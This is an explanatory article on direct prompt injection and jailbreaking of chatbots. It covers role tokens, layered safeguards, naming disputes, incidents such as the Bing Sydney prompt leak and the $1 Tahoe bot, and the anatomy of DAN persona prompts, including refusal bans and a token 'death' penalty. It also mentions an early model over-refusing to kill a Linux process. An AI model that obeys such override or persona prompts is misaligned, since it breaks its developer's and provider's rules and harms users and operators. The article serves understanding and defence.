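# Direct prompt injection and jailbreaking of chatbots

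## How a chatbot receives its instructions

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce more text. Users have tried to get chatbots to ignore their instructions for about as long as the public has had access to chatbots. Security researchers call this direct prompt injection when the instructions come from whoever built the chatbot, and it is usually called jailbreaking when the target is the safety rules that the model's maker trained into it. Both kinds of attack depend on how a model takes in text.

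The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and sets its safety rules. A developer uses that model to build a particular chatbot, such as a shop's help desk or a homework tutor. The user is the person typing to the chatbot. One company can be both provider and developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software produces everything a chatbot writes by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again, until it picks a token that means "stop".

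The loop alone does not make a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this by giving two models an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only learned to continue text, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

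Part of that further training teaches the model how conversations are structured. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, explains that the models could continue any text but are trained on lists of messages in which they play only one participant, the assistant. Developers use special tokens to help the model tell the participants apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as reserved vocabulary entries with structural rather than linguistic meaning. OpenAI has published the format it uses for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. One token opens each message, the name of a role follows (such as "user"), a second token introduces the content, and a third closes the message. The opening token is number 200006 in the vocabulary and appears in the same sequence as the words around it.

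Developers choose these markers as they like. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of PLaMo 2, a Japanese model, used a single dedicated separator where an earlier OpenAI format had two, and they also had to choose whether instructions should count as a system prompt or as user input. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that the same role has entirely different token sequences in different model families. A model handles its own developer's markers properly because it learned the boundaries between speakers in training, the same way it learned grammar. In an exercise by Lambert, a small base model with no conversational training rambles and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers to the same prompts and stops where it should.

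### One conversation, seen from both sides

Suppose a furniture shop runs a help bot. A customer logs in and asks when her bookcase will arrive. The bot replies that the bookcase left the warehouse on Monday and should reach her on Thursday. She then asks whether she can return it if it is too wide for the alcove, and the bot tells her that she has 30 days, provided she keeps the packaging. Her screen shows two questions and two answers, each in its own bubble.

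Before writing its second answer, the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The sequence starts with a marker for a system message, in which the provider gives the model's name and today's date. After a closing marker, a developer marker introduces the shop's standing instructions to help with orders and returns, keep it brief, offer no discounts, and look up the order when someone asks about a delivery. The customer's first question follows under a user marker. The next two messages, which she never saw, are the model's request to look up her order and the result, a line of dates and a warehouse code. The first answer follows under an assistant marker, and then her second question. The next two paragraphs are from the shop's returns policy, which the shop's software fetched because she had asked about sending something back. The sequence ends with a marker that opens an assistant message,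 and the model continues from there.

The layout follows a worked example in OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format, where the lookup is for the weather in San Francisco. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and puts the shop's text in a "developer" message, though it notes that people commonly call the developer message the system prompt. In that more useful sense, a system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, placed before anything the user types. For each new answer, the software sends the conversation again with the latest message at the end, so the model always receives the shop's instructions and the customer's words together.

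In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the intended arrangement, in which each role has a degree of privilege. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model may use a tool's output as information but should never follow instructions in it. They then tested whether models keep track of roles in this way. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under each marker, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to a harmless conversation about gardening.

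With the correct markers in place, the passages of the model's own reasoning registered, on average, as 85 per cent likely to be its reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with every marker removed, and 85 per cent when the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as the user's text. The result depended on the style of the writing, and the markers barely affected it. That case study used one short conversation and one fairly small model, but in several other models, text written like a user's also registered mostly as user text when it carried a tool's marker. The provider controls the markers, but users can choose their writing style, and Ye and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often the more a model confused the roles.

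### What a user may try to override

The system prompt is the layer closest to the user. It turns a general model into a particular product and keeps it to its job. OpenAI gives invented examples, such as a recipe assistant that declines a question about sports news, a tutor that offers a pupil hints instead of the solution, and a shop's agent that will not promote a competitor. The company gives developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. It also notes that users usually cannot see these instructions and may want something different from what the developer wants. A large part of the system prompt's appeal is that a developer can rewrite it in minutes. But it is only text in the sequence, and it works only to the extent that the model tends to follow it. Providers train models to rank a developer's text above a user's,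 which makes the system prompt harder to override but does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

The provider carries out safety training, which aims to prevent serious harm in every product built on the model, whatever the developer writes. In the standard method, as Lambert describes it, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the provider then adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. If people prefer a refusal to a recipe for a nerve agent, the model becomes more likely to refuse. OpenAI lists rules that neither developers nor users can lift. For instance, the model may explain in general terms what methamphetamine is, but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even for a historical or educational purpose. It should also decline to give out a mayor's personal phone number. Even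 a system message that declares a special testing mode is not supposed to override the most basic of these rules.

Training stores the rules in the model's numerical weights as a tendency to refuse, and no separate program checks requests against a list of forbidden topics before the model answers. This tendency can lead the model to refuse too much or too little. Lambert reproduces an early model's reply to someone who wanted to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a running program. The model declined to help harm a process "or any other living being". Lambert thinks system prompts are partly to blame for such over-refusal, alongside training. Jailbreakers hope for the opposite error, in which the model answers a request it should have refused. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that no training process can cover every case and that a model may behave well in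 training for unintended reasons, which leaves room for unusual wording to get past a refusal.

A chatbot may also use classifiers, which are separate models that read the user's prompt, or the answer before the user gets it, and judge whether it is harmful. Lambert names WildGuard and Llama Guard as examples. The provider usually runs its own classifiers, and a developer can add more, to catch what the main model's training lets through. A classifier returns only a verdict, and ordinary software then blocks the message or lets it pass, so a user who has talked the model into a forbidden answer may still never see it. The verdict is a statistical judgement and can be wrong. OpenAI says that its *Model Spec* covers only the model, and that monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies are further layers of the system.

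These layers protect against different things. If the furniture shop's customer talks the bot into a 20 per cent discount, she has bypassed only the system prompt, because the provider has no rule against discounts and a classifier for weapons questions will not flag one. If she asks the same bot how to build a bomb, the provider's rules and the classifier are bigger obstacles than the shop's instructions.

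### Retrieval, tools and authorisation

A model can draw only on what it learned in training and the text in its sequence, so developers use retrieval and tools to add more text. Retrieval fetches documents, such as the shop's returns policy, from a document store and places them in the model's input. A tool is a program the model can call, such as the order lookup. To call one, the model writes a request in an agreed format and stops. The surrounding software then runs the program, appends the result to the sequence and starts the model again. Some tools only look up information, but others send emails or delete files, and OpenAI asks for extra care with those because their effects can be difficult or impossible to reverse.

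When a chatbot can reach private data, the customers' privacy depends on what decides who may see it. The shop could let the lookup tool accept any order number and write in the system prompt that the bot must discuss only the customer's own orders. A well-chosen message could then get the bot to reveal a stranger's home address. Alternatively, the lookup program could take the customer's identity from her login and return only the orders on her account. This is authorisation, a check by ordinary software of whether a given person may see given data. No wording can then extract the stranger's address, because the program ignores the conversation when it decides which orders to return, and the address never enters the sequence.

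*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares chatbots with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the typed text apart so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, since it receives both instructions and data as tokens from which it predicts the next one. David C therefore puts more weight on fixed safeguards outside the model, and passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An earlier NCSC post advised organisations to design their systems and data flows so that they could accept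 the worst case.

The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, describes prompt injection as an attempt to get information or actions the user is not entitled to. It warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as chatbots on the open internet.

### The attacker at the text box

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what they can do. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre defines a direct attack as one in which the attacker types malicious instructions into the chat field. This attacker has permission to use the chatbot and does not need to break into anything. In an indirect attack, someone hides the instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will process.

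A user who can only type into the chatbot's text box cannot edit the system prompt, retrain the model or switch off a classifier. The user normally cannot forge a role marker either, because well-built software treats a typed imitation as ordinary text. Developers have more freedom. OpenAI, for example, lets them send the model any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model did not generate.

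Even with only a text box, a user can rephrase a request, switch languages, spread it over twenty messages or start a new conversation, and each reply gives some hint of what to try next. The software also usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same words can fail once and work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests will fail however often a user repeats them, while an attacker who learns from the refusals may have better odds than the formula gives.

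Repeated attempts are riskier for an attacker when someone is monitoring the system. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the early failures can reveal it. OpenAI can act against the accounts of people who break its usage policies. How much this deters people depends on the setting. An employee signed in to a company system under her own name risks her job, while someone using a free chatbot under a throwaway account risks very little.

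## Direct prompt injection and jailbreaking defined and told apart

### Discovery and naming, 2022

In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a data scientist named Riley Goodside posted the first public demonstrations of prompt injection on Twitter. He typed an instruction for GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then wrote a longer instruction, warning the model that the text might contain directions meant to trick it and that it must keep translating anyway. GPT-3 output the taunt again.

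The software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" the next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers who used GPT-3 had no separate slots for their own messages and the user's. To build a translation service, they wrote an instruction, added the customer's text to the end and sent OpenAI the result as a single string. Programmers had made much the same mistake with databases, so Willison borrowed the name from SQL injection. He also entered a request for a copy of the prompt as the text to be translated, and GPT-3 printed the developer's instruction and then translated his attack into Spanish.

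On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. Users quickly got it to recite its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. One user got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reproduces Willison's post about the episode as *Report 2093*.

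The security company Preamble found the weakness before Goodside did, in tasks where GPT-3 classified text, and reported it privately to OpenAI by email on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged the email within half an hour. Preamble published its report on 22 September, and the next day its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment on Bruce Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, credits Cefalu with reporting the flaw first and Goodside with making it public.

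### The first measurements

These anecdotes showed little about how often such attacks worked. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, such as one for correcting grammar, and inserted attacks where the user's text would go. Their software assembled each attack from interchangeable parts: an order to ignore the earlier instructions, a run of characters to separate the attack from the text before it, and a target phrase for the model to output. They changed one part at a time to see which parts mattered.

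In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model output a target phrase instead of doing the application's task. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to make the model output the application's instructions.

Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time against text-davinci-002, the strongest GPT-3 model in the test, when the attack tried to make it print a hostile sentence about humans. The rate fell to 49.3 per cent with a more violent sentence and rose to 70 per cent with a harmless one. Without a separator, it was only 43.6 per cent. Prompt leaking was harder, and a plain order to print the instructions worked 2.9 per cent of the time. Asking the model to spell-check them raised the rate to 12.1 per cent, and adding the word "instead" raised it to 23.6 per cent. These small changes of wording made an eightfold difference, which is one reason a developer can learn very little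 from a handful of failed attempts.

Older and smaller models were harder to hijack. Attacks succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time against text-ada-001 and 30.5 per cent of the time against text-davinci-001. Perez and Ribeiro conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. This is plausible, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. But five models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, and the smaller babbage model was hijacked more often than curie. The researchers also attacked undefended example prompts, not live products. Still, the experiment shows that an amateur with a few stock phrases could hijack an unprotected GPT-3 application more often than not.

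### Whose rule, and whose text

Both of these attacks target a developer's instructions. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the public a model with extensive safety training, and users began trying to get past that training too. It helps to sort the resulting attacks by whose rule the model breaks and who wrote the text that made it do so.

In direct prompt injection, the user writes text that makes the model break one of the developer's rules, while in indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the text. In a jailbreak, the model breaks one of the provider's safety rules, usually because of something the user wrote.

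| | The user wrote the text | A third party wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The model breaks the developer's rule** | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| **The model breaks the provider's safety rule** | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection that carries a jailbreak |

The bottom right corner needs both terms because "injection" describes how the text arrived and "jailbreak" describes what it achieved. The glossary on Real Python, a site for programmers, notes the same overlap, since text planted by an attacker can use a jailbreaker's framing. A single user message can also be both an injection and a jailbreak, as when someone gets the furniture shop's bot to stop discussing furniture and explain how to build a bomb.

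The answer to the first question also shows who can fix the fault. If a customer talks the bot into a discount, the shop can have its checkout software set prices instead of the bot. The provider can do little, since it doesn't know which discounts the shop allows. If the bot explains how to make a nerve agent, the provider can train the model to refuse more reliably, which benefits every product built on that model.

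The distinction is less clear with ChatGPT, where OpenAI is both provider and developer. A user who gets ChatGPT to drop its usual tone has overridden a product decision, while one who gets instructions for making a weapon has broken a safety rule. OpenAI set both rules, so the distinction depends on whether it set the rule in question as provider or as developer.

### Rival usages

Not everyone uses the terms this way. In March 2024, Willison (2024) published the post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* because he kept seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a note on a personal blog, records his definitions. For Willison, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to a prompt its developer wrote. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters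 built into the model. If nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text, he does not count the attack as prompt injection.

This definition persuaded some specialists. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes a discussion on X that changed its author's mind. Goodside had presented a new attack using invisible text. Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison replied with his distinction.

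Willison's definition explains why prompt injection resembles SQL injection. It covers both direct and indirect attacks, since both put text the developer should not trust next to the developer's prompt. But the presence of joined text is a poor test on its own for telling prompt injection from jailbreaking. Most consumer chatbots now have a system prompt, so almost anything a user types, including a jailbreak, is untrusted text joined to trusted text. To tell prompt injection and jailbreaking apart in these chatbots, Willison has to rely on the other half of his account, which is whether the attack targets the application or the model's safety rules.

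OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, takes a broader view. Prompt injection tops its widely used list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. An early version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM01*, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as two names for a malicious user overwriting or revealing the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead defines prompt injection as any case in which a prompt changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Jailbreaking is then one form of prompt injection, in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. The OWASP (2026) edition came out on 3 August. It keeps jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection and identifies it by the attacker's goal, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing.

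There is a good case for OWASP's usage. Someone responsible for a bank's chatbot has to worry about any input that makes it misbehave, and may not care whether the broken rule came from the bank or the model's provider. The attacks also exploit the same weakness, since the model receives all its rules and all the user's text through the same channel. But the broad category makes claims about "prompt injection" harder to interpret. Respan reports that OWASP sorted 6,639 recorded incidents into categories for the 2026 edition. Prompt injection came first in the practitioners' vote but fell outside the top ten by number of incidents. The project's leaders attribute this to strong defences that keep successful attacks out of public databases. That may be right, but interpreting the count for any particular product would require knowing how many of the incidents were jailbreaks and how many involved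 planted text.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses another criterion, the type of disguise. In a jailbreak, the attacker makes a harmful request look benign, while in prompt injection the attacker makes user text look like instructions from the system. This fits Goodside's examples fairly well, but it fits badly with a case Willison recorded in September 2022. Google had put its LaMDA model in a chat meant to stay on the subject of dogs, and a user found that she could get it to talk about something else by asking it to say something about dogs at the end "so it counts". She got round the developer's rule without disguising anything or claiming any authority.

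Many people use the terms as synonyms. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques that can help each other, because an attacker can use an injection to jailbreak a model or a jailbreak to make an injection easier. Using the terms interchangeably does little harm in casual conversation, but it matters more when a company says its product resists "prompt injection". The claim could cover customers who try to override the product's instructions, emails that contain malicious instructions, requests for weapons information, or all three.

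### Four hard cases

A developer tells a bot to translate whatever the user enters, but a user persuades it to write a poem about the sea. This is direct prompt injection under all of the main definitions, even though the poem is harmless. It also exactly fits the definition of goal hijacking in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025), where the system prompt *S* sets a goal *G* and the user's input *P* makes the model pursue a different goal *G′*.

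The case is less clear if the user types "Write a poem about the sea" because she wants that sentence translated into French. A model that writes the poem has made the same mistake, treating text it should translate as an instruction, but no one has attacked it. Prompt injection exploits this confusion, which can also cause ordinary errors.

A user can run a model with no system prompt and ask it to play a character who has no rules, as in DAN ("Do Anything Now"), the best-known prompt of this kind. If the model then answers a question it would normally refuse, the user has jailbroken it. Under Willison's definition, this cannot be prompt injection, because there is no developer's rule to override and no trusted prompt for the user's text to join. OWASP would count it as prompt injection, because it defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This is the clearest disagreement between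 the two definitions, and it is only about classification.

A user can unknowingly paste someone else's instructions into a chatbot. Suppose a recruiter copies in a CV and asks for a summary. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV, in white text on a white background, that tells any language model to recommend him. The recruiter doesn't see the line, and the chatbot recommends the applicant.

When an applicant's hidden line reaches a chatbot in a recruiter's own message, it is better described as indirect injection, because the applicant wrote the instructions and they work against the recruiter. It still looks like direct injection, since the recruiter literally supplied the instructions. Real Python defines direct injection as the kind where the person at the interface supplies them. A safeguard that gives the recruiter's messages more authority than a web page will also give that authority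 to the hidden line, and punishing the account that sent the message would punish the wrong person.

A customer asks a shop's bot for her neighbour's delivery address, without using any trick, and the bot gives it to her. Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on what the developer had told the bot. If the system prompt contained no rule about other people's addresses, there was nothing to override, and the developer had given the bot access to data that it should not have been able to pass on. If the system prompt did forbid it, the model followed the customer's text instead of the developer's, and the result is the same as in a successful injection, though she may not have known that she was breaking a rule.

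The fix is much the same whichever label is used. Both versions lack an authorisation check, as does the case where an employee asks an HR bot about a colleague's pay. A developer who classifies the second version as an attack may respond by writing a stricter system prompt, but the next customer could still get the neighbour's address by wording the question differently.

### Bing, a car dealer and a parcel firm

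Three incidents made direct prompt injection familiar to people outside the field. Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. Within two days, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told it to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was at the start of the text above. It replied with a list of rules, including that its internal codename was Sydney and that it must not disclose this name. Liu's prompt stopped working later that week, but he found another that produced the same text. Microsoft later confirmed that the rules were genuine, said they were part of a list it was still adjusting, and kept the service running.

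In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and said his budget was one dollar. The bot agreed. Other visitors got it to write computer code and recommend cars from rival brands. The dealership took the bot down, and Bakke did not get the car.

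The following month Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to trace a missing parcel using the delivery firm DPD's chatbot. The bot could not help, so he asked it for a joke and then for a poem about a useless chatbot. He also got it to swear at him and to call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. His screenshots spread widely. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

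All three users overrode or got around the developer's intentions, and none needed to defeat a safety rule about serious harm. Each bot did what its user asked, though newspapers could reasonably say that the bots had "gone rogue". The DPD case is also close to that of the customer who just asks. Beauchamp told the bot to disregard its rules when he wanted it to swear, but his request for a poem was an ordinary one that a bot restricted to parcel enquiries should have declined.

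The damage in these cases was mostly embarrassment, largely because the bots could only produce text. If the dealership had connected its chatbot to software that could issue a sales contract, its lawyers would have had to deal with the result of Bakke's joke.

### Extracting the system prompt

Liu's attack on Bing is an example of system prompt extraction, which Perez and Ribeiro call prompt leaking. The model can copy from the system prompt as easily as from the rest of its input, and a developer's instruction to keep the text private is only another line in that prompt. The spell-checking trick from 2022 suggests that such an instruction may fail because the model can treat a request to correct the text as an ordinary editing task and output the text.

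An extracted prompt may be inaccurate. A language model can make up plausible instructions, so a single reply is weak evidence. Liu's result was stronger because another student, Marvin von Hagen, got matching text from Bing Chat by a different method, and Microsoft then confirmed it.

People disagree about whether prompt extraction does any harm. In his 2022 post, Willison expected prompts to become important intellectual property, since a start-up's product might consist largely of a carefully written prompt. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* describes the system prompt as a valuable and confidential asset that companies normally protect. Perez and Ribeiro add that an attacker who has read the prompt's rules can design better attacks on them.

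OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* takes the other side, although OWASP lists leakage as a risk in its own right. It says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The underlying mistake is to put a database password in the prompt or to let the model decide which users may see which records. OWASP also points out that an attacker can work out many of the rules without seeing them, by sending messages and noticing what the bot refuses. Anthropic goes further by publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps, and says that revealing them is no cybersecurity risk.

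This disagreement is partly about different kinds of harm. A company loses something when a rival copies its prompt, even if no customer data was in danger. On the security question, OWASP has the better argument. One of its own examples is a bank whose system prompt gives a daily transaction limit of 5,000 dollars, and OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get round it. But knowing the limit helps the attacker only if the chatbot is what enforces it, in which case the bank was exposed before the prompt leaked.

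Perez and Ribeiro's argument still has some force, because reading the exact rules saves an attacker time. That advantage grows as developers hide more material from users. OWASP renamed the category Hidden Context Exposure for 2026. As Respan describes it, the new entry also covers retrieved policy documents and descriptions of the tools a model can call, and it treats a leak as a security matter when the leak reveals secrets or materially increases what an attacker can do. An attacker might learn from a list of tools that a customer service bot can issue refunds, which is more useful than learning its codename. SecureFlag, a security training company, advises developers to assume that users can discover all of this hidden material and to keep secrets out of it.

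## DAN and the persona prompts, 2022 to 2026

Persona prompts are jailbreaks that give the model a character to play, such as DAN. DAN came from a 22-year-old college student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider and gave reporters only his first name, Walker. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, he published a prompt telling the chatbot to pretend to be DAN. In The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he said he wanted to see whether he could get around ChatGPT's restrictions and show that they weren't very strict.

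Other people on the ChatGPT forum were already giving the bot roles. Some had it imitate a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl", and others built intentionally evil versions. Walker wanted DAN to be neutral and spent about an hour and a half testing it, according to Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). As DAN, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for killing President Kennedy, called its thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted", and explained in what order to pull out someone's teeth to cause the most pain.

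Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked, so they rewrote it and numbered the new versions. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, credits a different Reddit user with the first guide to DAN, on 15 December, and dates version 2.0 to the following day. The maker of version 2.5 noticed that certain words in the prompt itself, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. Version 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023. On 4 February a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which threatened the character with death, and it spread far beyond Reddit. By 7 February there was a DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN", according to Vice.

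Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was blocking each version as it appeared. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, though its chief technology officer had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. The suspicion was reasonable but hard to prove at the time, because a prompt can fail by chance and a weekly update can change the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to DAN.

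### The parts of a DAN prompt

The prompts differed in length and tone, but by February 2023 most of them combined the same few parts.

A user began by giving ChatGPT a character to play, usually another AI model with its own name. Role play is an ordinary use of a chatbot, so this made a forbidden request look like a request for fiction. The user had no power to lift the provider's rules, but could then write that they did not apply to the character. Walker's prompt described DAN as free of the usual limits on AI, and DAN 5.0 added that these included OpenAI's own content policy.

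The user then banned ChatGPT's stock phrases for refusing requests and told it to make up the information instead. A chatbot is more likely to answer if it cannot begin its reply with an apology.

SessionGloomy's addition was a penalty. DAN started with 35 "tokens", which were points in a game, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. Each refusal took away four, so the ninth would use up the supply and DAN would cease to exist. CNBC's *ChatGPT's jailbreak tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) compared the scheme to a game show with an unwilling contestant. The threat was empty, because users cannot shut ChatGPT down and the score existed only as text in the conversation. SessionGloomy and many others nonetheless reported that it brought ChatGPT back into character. The Washington Post explained that ChatGPT had learned to produce plausible responses, and that acting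 afraid and giving in is a plausible response to a death threat. Safety training made ChatGPT more likely to refuse, and the prompt worked when the instruction to play along had the stronger effect.

The last common part was a reminder, a set phrase for the user to type when ChatGPT went back to its normal voice. In the answer about Hitler, ChatGPT added the reminder at the end on its own.

Many versions also asked for two answers to every question, one from ChatGPT and one from the character. This format dates back at least to the December 2022 prompt that Know Your Meme reproduces, though it is sometimes taken for a later refinement. Later versions changed the labels, and Digital Trends' *What is a DAN prompt for ChatGPT?* describes some that called the unrestricted voice "Developer Mode" or "Boss". The format let the model refuse first and then answer anyway. It also produced striking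 screenshots, with the polite reply above the rude one. The contrast was poor evidence of what ChatGPT "really" thought, because the user had asked for two different answers.

In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues tested which parts of a persona prompt matter. They used a prompt called AIM, which casts the model as an amoral adviser to Machiavelli, and changed one element at a time while asking for misinformation. Renaming the character made little difference, which fits the many DAN variants that changed the name and worked about equally well. Removing either the statements about the character's immorality or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. Removing the demand for detail made the answers less detailed without making refusals much more common. Yu and colleagues analyzed the parts of only this prompt and did not test a penalty, so SessionGloomy's theory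 that he was scaring the model remains unproven.

### What sceptical testers found

Not everyone could make DAN work. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell got ChatGPT to adopt the character and even sound frightened, but it still would not help him steal sweets from a petrol station. He reckoned that for every Reddit comment claiming success, two reported failure, and he compared the practice to a religious ritual. When Vice's reporters asked DAN for the worst word it knew and for a government secret, it declined both while staying in character. Futurism reported that SessionGloomy himself admitted ChatGPT "snaps awake" if a request is too obvious.

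The successes were often ambiguous. One user got DAN to name North Korea as the worst-managed country, and Gorrell doubted that this broke any of OpenAI's rules. According to Getahun, users in ChatGPT's earliest weeks could get past its restrictions simply by asking it to ignore its rules, so some results credited to DAN may not have needed a character. Digital Trends later found prompts that seemed to work but only made the chatbot rude.

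The instruction to make things up also made DAN's answers unreliable. Know Your Meme's *Who or what is ChatGPT DAN* quotes an exchange in which DAN told a user that the sky was purple and made of jellybeans. DAN also told Walker and his fellow users that the singularity, the point at which AI supposedly escapes human control, would occur at 11:11 a.m. on 21 December 2045. Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* describes a later SessionGloomy prompt, DAN Heavy, which contained the same instruction and produced nonsense that looked like malware.

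Whether the model invented its answer matters more for some rules than for others. If DAN writes a racist insult, the rule against hate speech has failed, whether or not the model invented anything. If DAN gives a recipe for a drug or an explosive, the screenshot shows that the model did not refuse, but a chemist would have to check whether the recipe would work. A DAN answer about a secret virus or a hidden government plot shows only that ChatGPT could follow an instruction to invent one.

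Still, other persona prompts from the same months got real information out of the model. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes one that made ChatGPT play an evil confidant. In that role, ChatGPT explained how to pick a lock, which it had refused to do when asked directly, and named the tools a locksmith would use. The same prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

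### Who shared the prompts

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023. He collected prompts from Reddit and other forums, added his own, and let visitors vote on which ones worked. A Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. Other jailbreakers used Discord, a chat service where people join groups by invitation.

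*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this material. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own tags. Three people then independently labeled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The collection is incomplete, since its earliest DAN prompt dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the first ones appeared on Reddit.

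Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one. Another 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 prompts over 250 days, adapting them to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites instead of Reddit or Discord. Some Discord users had asked each other not to post their prompts in public because they thought companies would notice them. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

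Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts rather than groups of people. The researchers measured how many small edits it would take to turn each prompt into every other, linked the most similar pairs, and used an algorithm to find the clusters. Over 90 per cent of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts. The eleven largest included one made up of the original DAN and its close variants, whose prompts averaged 426 tokens, and one built around "Developer Mode", whose prompts averaged 934.

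### Testing the prompts on forbidden questions

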